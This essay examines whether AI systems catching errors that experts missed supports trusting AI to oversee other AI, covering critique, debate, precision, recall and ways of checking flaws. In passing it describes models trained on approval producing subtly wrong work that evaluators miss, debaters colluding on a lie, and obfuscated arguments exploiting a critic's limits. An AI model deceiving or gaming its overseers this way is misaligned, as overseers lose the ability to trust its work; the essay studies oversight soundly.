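# AI-found errors that human experts missed, as evidence for trusting AI oversight

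## The argument from AI-found errors to trust in AI oversight

AI systems now find mistakes in computer code, mathematical proofs and scientific papers that qualified people had read and approved. Some researchers treat these finds as evidence about whether people can use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, whose work no person can fully check. The argument is that a system that catches mistakes experts overlooked may also be able to oversee work that experts cannot follow. These are different tasks, and the strength of the argument depends a good deal on why the experts overlooked the mistakes and how often the AI system is itself wrong.

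Supervising an AI system means judging its output well enough to correct it, during training or before someone relies on the result. One obstacle is the quantity of output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect volume to overwhelm human review long before difficulty does. Volume is also a problem when people investigate AI systems after the fact. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI do much of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, examine how the investigators could know that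 the AI's account of the other AI was true.

The other obstacle is the difficulty of judging the work. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, observes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that much current safety work relies on this. Without it, improving a model becomes like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Some work is already hard to judge even when people can read all of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point to tasks that lack a clear criterion of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety.

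A supervisor's blind spots also do more damage in AI oversight than in ordinary quality control, because developers train models on human approval. A model rewarded for the evaluator's approval may learn to produce work that looks right but is wrong in ways the evaluator never notices. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this danger.

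Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work that is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check unaided. The concern with quantity goes back to a 2016 formulation of the problem as how to make the most of limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. They expect any solution to involve getting "trustworthy information from untrustworthy models".

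*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the main competing oversight methods. In debate, two AI agents argue and a judge evaluates their claims. In a prover-verifier game, a capable model has to produce solutions that a weaker model can verify. In critique, which is simpler than either, one model points out possible flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real.

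An example from Saunders and colleagues shows the appeal. A story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does everything himself, and it ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader who had missed the clue can confirm the critique by glancing at the last line. The method relies on this difference in effort. Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that judging the help is easier than judging the work, just as verifying a reported bug is easier than finding it.

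Checking a reported error is sometimes not much easier than finding it. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled several occasions when she thought a criticism of her code by OpenAI's AI code reviewer was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. The person judging the criticism also needs relevant knowledge. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier experiments in which simple oversight methods had appeared to work, and finds that the human judges probably owed part of their success to knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

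### The argument in five steps

Written out, the reasoning from AI-found errors to AI oversight goes like this:

1. Qualified people examined a piece of work and passed it.
2. An AI system examined the same work and reported a flaw.
3. The flaw is real.
4. So AI critique adds something that people lack.
5. So people can rely on AI critique to supervise AI.

Steps 1 to 3 are observations. The journal has a record that its referees accepted the paper, the AI system's report is on file, and somebody has checked the flaw. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences. Few researchers would state step 5 so strongly, but weaker versions are common. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that critiques raised the rate at which people spotted a planted flaw from 27% to 45%, and described the results as grounds for optimism about AI help on much harder evaluations. The announcement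 also acknowledged that summaries are not hard for people to evaluate, so the optimism depends on the result carrying over to harder tasks.

### What "humans missed it" can mean

Step 1 sounds like a plain fact, yet "examined and passed" covers very different amounts of examining.

Experts sometimes miss an error because nobody checked the work closely. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports, from its author's experience, that few referees in economic theory read the proofs. It attributes this to how little money or recognition refereeing earns, which leads even well-meaning referees to save effort. In software, Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An error that survives this kind of approval may be one that any competent person would have caught by reading the work line by line.

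Sometimes a reviewer did look, but briefly or without the right background. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains why its AI critic outdid paid code reviewers, putting short human reviews first, reviewers' lack of domain knowledge second, and the difficulty of the bugs only third.

In other cases experts searched hard and failed, though clear examples are rarer and the closest ones come from old conjectures. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5 and that a proof-checking program confirmed it within a day. Mathematicians had failed to refute a false statement, which is different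 from accepting a faulty proof. Liu adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open, so it is unclear how much effort they had put into the dimensions where the counterexample was found.

The "something that people lack" in step 4 depends on which of these histories applies to the error. It is time if nobody had read the proof, and an ability if experts had searched for years. This matters for oversight because finding an error in an unread proof is decent evidence that AI can help when there is too much work for people to check, but very little evidence that it can help when the work is too difficult for them.

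### Counting catches and misses

Steps 4 and 5 both depend on rates, which can't be calculated from a single catch. Suppose a company has 100 small programs that a human reviewer has read and approved, and ten of them contain one bug each. The company runs an AI auditor, meaning an AI system asked to find errors in existing work, whether a person or an AI produced it. The auditor claims to have found an error in each of twelve programs. Engineers check all twelve claims and find that six are right.

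| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | An auditor's claim that a particular error exists, before anyone has checked it | 12 |
| Confirmed catch | A flag that a later check has shown to be a real error | 6 |
| False alarm | A flag that turns out not to be an error | 6 |
| Precision | The share of flags that are real errors | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Recall | The share of real errors that get flagged | 6 of 10, or 60% |
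| Base rate | The share of items that contain an error before any audit | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Clean report | An audit that flags nothing | 88 programs |
| Added signal | Real errors the auditor catches that the existing human checks would have missed, weighed against the cost of its false alarms | 6 bugs, against 6 false alarms |

The company in this story knows only part of the right-hand column. It checked twelve flags and six held up, so it knows the precision, but it can't calculate recall or the base rate because it doesn't know that there were ten bugs. Researchers who plant errors can have the opposite gap, knowing recall but not precision. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and found that the best single system caught 71, but did not measure false alarms.

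Step 4 depends on added signal. All six catches count as added signal here because the human reviewer had already let those programs through. If the auditor had run first, the reviewer might have found some of the six anyway, and those would not count.

### Three things "rely on" could mean

Step 5 is vague about what relying on AI critique involves. It could mean any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

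- AI auditors are worth running.
- Their flags deserve belief before anyone has checked them.
- Their silence deserves belief.

Whether an auditor is worth running is a matter of costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written account of the OpenAI reviewer, give a rule for when a flag is worth showing to a programmer. Rearranged, it says that the flag pays when

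$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{checking}} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Take the 50% precision of the example, an hour to check each flag, and another hour lost whenever a false alarm leads someone to "repair" correct code. The right-hand side comes to an hour and a half, so a flag pays if the average real bug would have cost more than three hours. Plenty of bugs cost more than that, and an auditor that is wrong half the time can easily earn its keep.

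The rule does not take recall into account. An auditor that misses most errors is still worth running if the few it reports are real and serious, which is why confirmed catches support the modest conclusion so well. OpenAI's developers accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers ignore a tool that raises too many. That seems sensible for a tool whose flags people will check, but it also makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence that there is no error.

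Trusting an AI's flags without checking them requires high precision on the kind of work in question. A confirmed catch does not establish that precision by itself, because someone had to check the flag to confirm it, and collections of impressive finds tend to leave out the flags that were wrong. In the example, acting on every flag without checking would mean changing six correct programs to fix six broken ones. This problem is pressing for AI oversight because scalable oversight is needed where people struggle to do the checking.

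Most of the well-known errors that AI has caught were made by people, so they show that an AI auditor can find human mistakes but not necessarily AI ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be different, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and they expect some not to resemble human errors at all. Still, Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints that OpenAI had released, after OpenAI's own review had missed them. Experts confirmed those mistakes, and Bowman and colleagues build the same safeguard into their test design, in which non-experts supervise a model with whatever AI help they can get and experts only grade the result at the end. The hope is that a method that keeps passing such tests can eventually be used without experts,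 but a record of confirmed catches is not enough to show that it can.

Trusting a clean report is the most demanding of the three, and oversight needs it most, since a supervisor who approves work relies on it having no serious errors. In the example, 84 of the 88 programs with clean reports are sound. That is about 95%, only about five percentage points above the 90% of all programs that were sound before the audit began.

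AI reviewers also miss many flaws that humans catch. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, pooled the reports of eight AI reviewers on machine learning papers and found that together they still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A model may also have some sign of a flaw that it doesn't report. The models that Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022 were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and the gap did not clearly close as the models grew.

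Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope. Liu and two co-authors ran twelve rounds of AI checks, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on an early draft of their AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than 55 years. None of the rounds found an error. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model than the one in those checks, then found an error that affected three places in the proof. Liu works with OSVerify's developers and chose the case to showcase the tool, so it cannot be used to estimate how often repeated checks miss an error. Still, if the rounds had been independent, each with the 60% recall of the example, the chance of all twelve missing the error would have been about 1 in 60,000. Either the rounds tended to miss the same errors or their recall on this one was close to zero, and Liu's team had no way to tell from twelve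 clean reports.

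## What a confirmed catch, a false alarm and a clean report each prove

A clean report is worth something only if the auditor would probably have objected had there been an error. A flag is worth something only if the auditor usually keeps quiet about sound work. Both conditions are matters of degree, and a little probability theory turns them into numbers. Besides the base rate $b$ and the recall $r$, the calculation needs the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of sound items that the auditor wrongly flags. (This is not one minus the precision, which is a share of flags.)

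### How reports change the odds of a flaw

Take 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed, and an auditor with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 flagged items, 60 are flawed, so the precision is 57%. Of the 895 items with clean reports, 40 are flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. The general formulas come from replacing the counts with shares. A share $br$ of all items is flawed and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is sound but flagged anyway, so

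$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The same step for the clean reports gives

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Both are cases of Bayes' theorem and are simpler when written as odds. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by $r/f$, which is 12 here, giving 12 to 9. A clean report multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, which is 0.42, giving 0.42 to 9.

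The starting odds matter a great deal. Here is the same auditor on three bodies of work:

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a flag | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

So nobody can apply a precision figure from rough drafts to well-tested code without asking how many errors each contained. The table also shows roughly how much recall oversight would need. For a clean report to lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1%, the auditor needs a recall of about 91%, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 99%. Repeating the audit would be easier than raising recall, but many rounds can miss the same error, as Liu's twelve clean reports on a faulty proof showed.

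Researchers seldom have all three numbers for real work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that look for security vulnerabilities, grades the systems by precision because nobody knows which vulnerabilities they missed in real software. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) measures only recall, using 40 code changes behind known vulnerabilities at one organisation.

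False alarms are also hard to count, because a flag that matches no known error may be a new discovery. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes an AI code auditor called Creed. Of 50 top-ranked findings that the researchers inspected, 23 matched vulnerabilities already on their list, which would put the precision at 46%. Another 14 were real vulnerabilities missing from the list, which raised the precision to 74%. Listed vulnerabilities were rarer further down the ranking. A person would have to read up to 310 findings, or about eight per vulnerability, to collect all 39 listed vulnerabilities that Creed could find. A rival tool required reading only 3.3 findings per vulnerability, but it found 21 vulnerabilities.

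One small test compared how often AI models flag faulty code and sound code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old security hole in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, ran six cheaper models three times each on the faulty function and three times each on the repaired version. The models flagged the faulty function in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. At face value, a flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.5, which would raise a 10% chance to about 14%. Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to report something.

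These models found the bug in all 18 runs, so their clean reports may be much better evidence. But even treating the runs as independent, that record is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, their clean reports would be about as informative as those of the auditor in the first table.

### Why a publicised catch is weak evidence

Fort showed eight cheaper models the function containing the FreeBSD bug, and all eight also spotted it. Fort acknowledges that this is not the same as finding the bug in a whole operating system, since someone had already isolated the function.

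Even a catch from a full search is hard to interpret, because auditors get many attempts and the public mostly hears about the best ones. Suppose each audit independently has a chance $q$ of producing a striking catch. All $n$ audits fail with probability $(1-q)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one striking catch}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives some real values for $q$. Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code that contained a vulnerability Heelan had found by hand. The model found it in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28 (the published figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the vulnerability in only 1 run out of 100.

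| Chance $q$ per audit | 1 audit | 100 audits | 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After a thousand audits, the 1% auditor is almost as certain as the 8% auditor to have an impressive catch to announce. The announcement proves that $q$ is above zero, but it doesn't help anyone tell which of the two auditors made it.

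The number of successes, reported with the number of runs, is much stronger evidence about the success rate per run, $q$, than the fact that at least one run succeeded. Suppose $q$ is either 8% or 1%. Learning that at least one of 100 runs succeeded favours 8% by a factor of only 1.6, while learning that exactly 8 succeeded favours it by a factor of about 20,000.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report both single catches and full counts. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

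Their counts are more useful. They ran three Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. All three produced crashes, so a headline about AI crashing widely used software could have described any of them. But the two older models each reached the third of five severity levels only once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs.

False alarms also increase in proportion to the number of attempts $n$, even after a catch has become nearly certain. In the runs on the longer code, o3 reported a second vulnerability, the one in the title, which Heelan had not known about. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar searched about 50 files for the FreeBSD bug with two small models. Both seemed to have missed it until a second run found it among many false alarms.

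### What an AI auditor adds to human review

How much an AI auditor helps depends on more than its recall, because people may have caught the same errors. In the 1,000-item example, suppose human reviewers catch 50 of the 100 flaws. That is fairly generous, since *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the median effectiveness of software inspections at about 30%, though results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%.

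The AI auditor caught 60 flaws. If people also caught $m$ of those 60, the AI found $60-m$ that people missed. The overlap $m$ can't exceed 50, because people caught only 50, and it can't be below 10, because 50 and 60 make 110 and there are only 100 flaws. So the AI found between 10 and 50 flaws that people missed. It also raised 45 false alarms, which is 4.5 for each new flaw in the worst case and 0.9 in the best.

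If the AI were equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not people had caught it, it would find 60% of their 50, making $m = 30$, and would add 30 that they missed. A more worrying possibility is that both mostly catch the easy flaws. If $m$ is 45, for example, the AI adds only 15 of the 50 flaws that people missed, so its recall on those flaws is 30%, half its overall recall.

Human review leaves 950 items, of which 50 (about 5.3%) are flawed. The AI flags 15 of these and 45 sound items, so its precision drops from 57% to 25%. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly, from 5.3% to 3.9%. For oversight, recall on the flaws people miss matters more than recall on all flaws.

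The errors found by AI and human reviewers can also overlap very little. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models with human experts in appraising research on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those four and three others that the evaluator had missed. Either reviewer alone would have missed three of the seven errors.

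### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Outside a constructed example, nobody knows the total number of flaws, but two reviewers can estimate it from the overlap in what they found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then see how many in a second catch carry marks. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes how software engineers have used the same idea to decide when to stop inspecting a document.

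Say one reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are common to both. If the second reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the first found it, the second should find about the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all $N$ errors:

$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{n_2}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If the reviewers catch 50 and 60 flaws, and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If 45 are the same, the estimate falls to $50 \times 60 / 45$, or about 67. Together the reviewers have then found 65 different flaws, so by this estimate two are left, when there are actually 35.

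This can happen even if neither reviewer copies the other. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard. People catch 46 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, the AI catches 48 and 12, and their catches are independent within each group. The expected overlap is then about 44 easy flaws and 1 hard one, or 45 in all. The estimate mostly covers the flaws that at least one reviewer is good at finding.

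The confidence interval doesn't reveal this error, because close agreement between the reviewers narrows the interval while making the estimate too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the usual formulas to two automated searches that flagged 49 and 56 items, 30 of them in common. The estimated total is 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The paper treats this as a diagnostic rather than a true total, because searches that tend to succeed on the same items push the estimate down. For the example with an overlap of 45, the same formulas give an interval from about 64 to 70.

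If two reviewers tend to find different errors, the estimate is too high instead. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used the method to count infections, notes that testing whether two sources are independent requires at least a third. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content* gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. AI makes it easy to add inspectors, but running one model four times does not provide four independent inspectors. In the cancer-research comparison, even different models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts named different ones.

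Small counts also make the estimate unreliable. The human evaluator and GPT-5 each found four errors and shared one, which gives an estimate of 16 errors in total. One more shared error would have cut it to eight. At a larger scale, low overlap does suggest that much remains undiscovered. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held software vulnerabilities each year. The low rate could mean that a huge number of vulnerabilities exist, but it could also partly reflect different people searching in different places.

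### Proving that a flaw exists and proving that none does

A single example is enough to prove that a flaw exists. Anyone can check an input that crashes a program, or a counterexample to a theorem, without repeating the search that produced it. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory, to separate real bugs from imaginary ones. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had found in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real.

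No single example can prove that there is no flaw, because that is a claim about every input or every step. Requiring witnesses also does little to make a clean report more reliable. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 items has to produce a witness for every flag, and this eliminates all 45 false alarms. By the two formulas, its precision rises from 57% to 100%, but the chance of a flaw after a clean report falls only from 4.5% to 4.3%.

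People can sometimes prove that no errors remain, either by testing every case when there are few or by writing a computer-checked proof that covers every input. Otherwise they have to rely on statistics. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next bug a user runs into is one that nobody has seen before. It divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs, so five such bugs in 1,000 encounters give 0.5%. In simulations where the true chance was known, the average estimate was never too low. With 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%.

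This bound applies to users who keep using the software as before. It gives little assurance against an attacker, who will look for the rare input that nobody has tried. It also doesn't limit how many bugs remain, so repeated scans can keep finding new ones, as they have in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

### How debate could make silence informative

Critique and debate may offer a way around the problem. If a critic can find any flaw and is rewarded for exposing one, a report of no flaws is excellent evidence that none exists. For such a critic, the recall $r$ in the formula for a clean report approaches 1, so the chance of a flaw approaches zero.

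Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. The range of questions the judge can settle grows with the number of statements the debaters make:

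| What the judge sees | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| A witness from Alice | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice's answer and Bob's objection | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A long debate | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". In the third row, Alice's answer has to survive every possible objection, but the judge needs to hear only one if Bob always chooses the best. With polynomially many statements, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

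They use counting primes to show how a weak judge can check an enormous computation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob, her opponent, challenges the second. Alice then claims two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. After two more rounds, she is claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 9 by 3.

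Alice can't hide a false total, because at least one of its halves must be false too. To check a count of the primes below about a trillion, Bob needs 40 challenges, and the judge still tests only one number for primality. If Alice tells the truth, no sequence of challenges can prove her wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation made of simple logical steps. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow. For a computation of $s$ steps, the judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which cover Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million steps. In effect, Bob's pointer turns a general claim of error into a witness, a specific step that the judge can check.

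The theory needs a critic that can find the bad step. If Bob overlooks it, the judge accepts a false answer after reading the same 23 bits. The theory rules this out by assuming unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) reduces the honest side's work from an exponential number of steps to a polynomial one. But its debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could judge, so they can no longer narrow the debate to one disputed point.

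When debaters do examine an argument piece by piece, Alice can exploit the critic's limits by splitting an easy question into pieces so hard that both debaters know one is false but neither can tell which. This obfuscated arguments problem appeared in experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy in which Bob assigns each piece a probability of being true and Alice has to show where a probability is wrong, with Bob winning if neither can locate the flaw.

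Some correct arguments also lose under this rule because they aren't "stable", meaning that a slight shift in the probabilities would change their conclusions. Three of the authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

Irving and colleagues also need the debaters to be about equally strong and to have opposed interests. A much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. If both debaters were rewarded for agreement that looked honest, they could agree on the same lie. The judge must also be able to see some facts that neither debater can fake, because debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden.

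Their one experiment met these conditions almost perfectly. Two AI debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a simple image classifier. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. The 88.9% result required the dishonest debater to name a false digit at the start. When it could adapt its false answer during the debate, accuracy was 74.4%. The debaters had full access to the judge when planning their moves, and they could not falsify the pixels they revealed.

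Human judges are less reliable than a rule for checking primes. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a single logical inference, but the judge may have to assess it without knowing what its words mean. Judges might also reject a sound argument because they already believe its conclusion is false.

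Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier as critiques accumulate. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, including school mathematics. People answering alone got 66% right. People comparing two such answers got 83%, and people who also saw two of those comparisons got 91%. Part of this gain came from pooling effort, since people who answered separately and then voted got 82% with the same total effort.

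On harder mathematics, where an AI model wrote the answers and critiques, adding layers of critique soon stopped helping. People scored 44% alone, 69% when judging the AI's answers, 70% when they also had its critiques, and 66% when they had critiques of those critiques. So an extra layer of criticism does not always make judging easier, and the theory depends on the judge getting the last step of a debate right.

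*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers a worst case in which judges can decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof. A critic with an input that crashes the program could still win such a debate. A critic that found nothing would have no comparable proof to offer, so the judge could not conclude from its silence that the work was sound.

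## How people check a finding they could not have made

A person who could never have found an error can often confirm it if the AI auditor supplies something to check, ideally a witness such as a counterexample or an input that crashes the program. Without a witness, the checker has to rely on someone's judgement. The times below are approximate.

| Check | What the checker receives | Skill and time | What a pass establishes |
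|---|---|---|---|
| Run a crashing input | A file or command | Building and running the program; minutes to hours | The program fails on that input |
| Run a failing test | A short program and an expected result | Reading the code and its documentation; minutes to hours | The code does not meet that expectation |
| Evaluate a counterexample | One specific case | Knowing the definitions; often minutes | The statement is false as written |
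| Recompute a number | Printed figures, or data and a method | Arithmetic or statistics; seconds to days | The figures do not agree |
| Formalize the argument | A statement and proof in a language that a computer can check | Reading the formal statement; minutes to weeks | The formal statement is true |
| Ask the author | A reply | Little skill; days or weeks of waiting | The author accepts the criticism |
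| Ask a second model | A verdict with reasons | Almost none; minutes | Two models agree |

### Crashing inputs and failing tests

Checking a bug by running an input that is reported to crash the program requires the least understanding. The checker builds the program, gives it the input and sees whether it crashes. A crash proves that there is a bug, though it doesn't show how much the bug matters.

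*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in software and technical standards using AI agents. The agents unanimously rejected a bug in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 MB, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent then found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the bug became a publicly listed vulnerability. More often, agents overstated the danger. When other agents reviewed the severity scores of nine findings, they lowered eight.

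Someone checking a finding has to read a failing test as well as run it, because the result the test expects can be wrong. A test that expects 29 February 2100 to exist will fail on a correct calendar program, because 2100 is not a leap year. A test can also measure the wrong thing. In Agarwal's search, one test appeared to confirm that the encryption library wolfSSL was leaking secret information, but it had detected one of the test's own calculations.

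### A false lemma at n = 2

Mathematical counterexamples can be even quicker to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, points out that a mathematician can verify in a few minutes that a lemma fails for $n = 2$, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

Suppose a long paper includes this lemma:

*For every $n \geq 2$, the only rearrangement of $n$ objects that commutes with every rearrangement is the one that leaves everything in place.*

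Two rearrangements commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. In the paper's proof, $\sigma$ is any rearrangement that moves an object, say from place $a$ to place $b$, and $\tau$ is the rearrangement that swaps the contents of $b$ and a third place $c$. Doing $\sigma$ and then $\tau$ moves the object from $a$ to $b$ to $c$. Doing $\tau$ first leaves the object at $a$, and $\sigma$ then moves it to $b$. The results differ, so $\sigma$ does not commute with $\tau$.

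An AI auditor claims that the lemma fails for $n = 2$. Two objects can only be left alone or swapped. Swapping and then doing nothing gives the same result as doing nothing and then swapping, and the swap commutes with itself. So the swap commutes with every rearrangement, even though it moves both objects, and the lemma is false. The example also shows where the proof goes wrong, because the proof chooses a third place and two objects have only two places.

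The lemma is true for $n \geq 3$, and the same proof works. But to certify the paper, a checker must find every later use of the lemma and see whether any of them needs the case $n = 2$. The checker must also read all the other proofs, including those the auditor did not criticise. Testing more cases is no substitute for reading the proofs. Ten objects have 3,628,800 rearrangements, and checking every pair would establish the lemma only for $n = 10$.

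A theorem can be true even if a step in its proof is false. Castillo-Ramirez asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper he co-wrote in 2023. According to the response, one proof described some mathematical objects incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez has checked a few dozen papers this way and confirmed all five mistakes the AI flagged, but he doesn't know how many it missed.

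### Recomputing a number and asking the author

An inconsistency between numbers can be just as quick to confirm. If a paper reports that 23 of 60 patients improved, or 48%, anyone with a calculator can find that 23 out of 60 is 38%. This proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which. The true figures might be 29 of 60 or 23 of 48, since both give 48%.

To check a number from a statistical model, a person needs the data and the method. A checker who gets a different answer may simply have made a different reasonable choice, such as how to treat missing values.

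The author may know which figure is the misprint. Authors have a reputation to protect, so an admission of error is usually better evidence than a denial. They also know what they intended, which outsiders can miss. For example, several AI agents in Agarwal's search agreed that they had found a defect in the official standard for the C++ programming language, but it was a deliberate design decision, documented only in a list of changes between versions of a proposal. When AI reports more possible errors than authors can answer, outside experts can examine them first, as they have for some of Claude's security findings.

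### Why ten reviewers can be less convincing than one test

The easiest check is to ask another AI model, and Agarwal relied on it heavily. For each candidate defect, some agents argued that it was real while others tried to refute it. Some of the refuters saw only the claim, so that the argument for it would not sway them. Candidates that survived went on to practical tests and then to a model from a different company.

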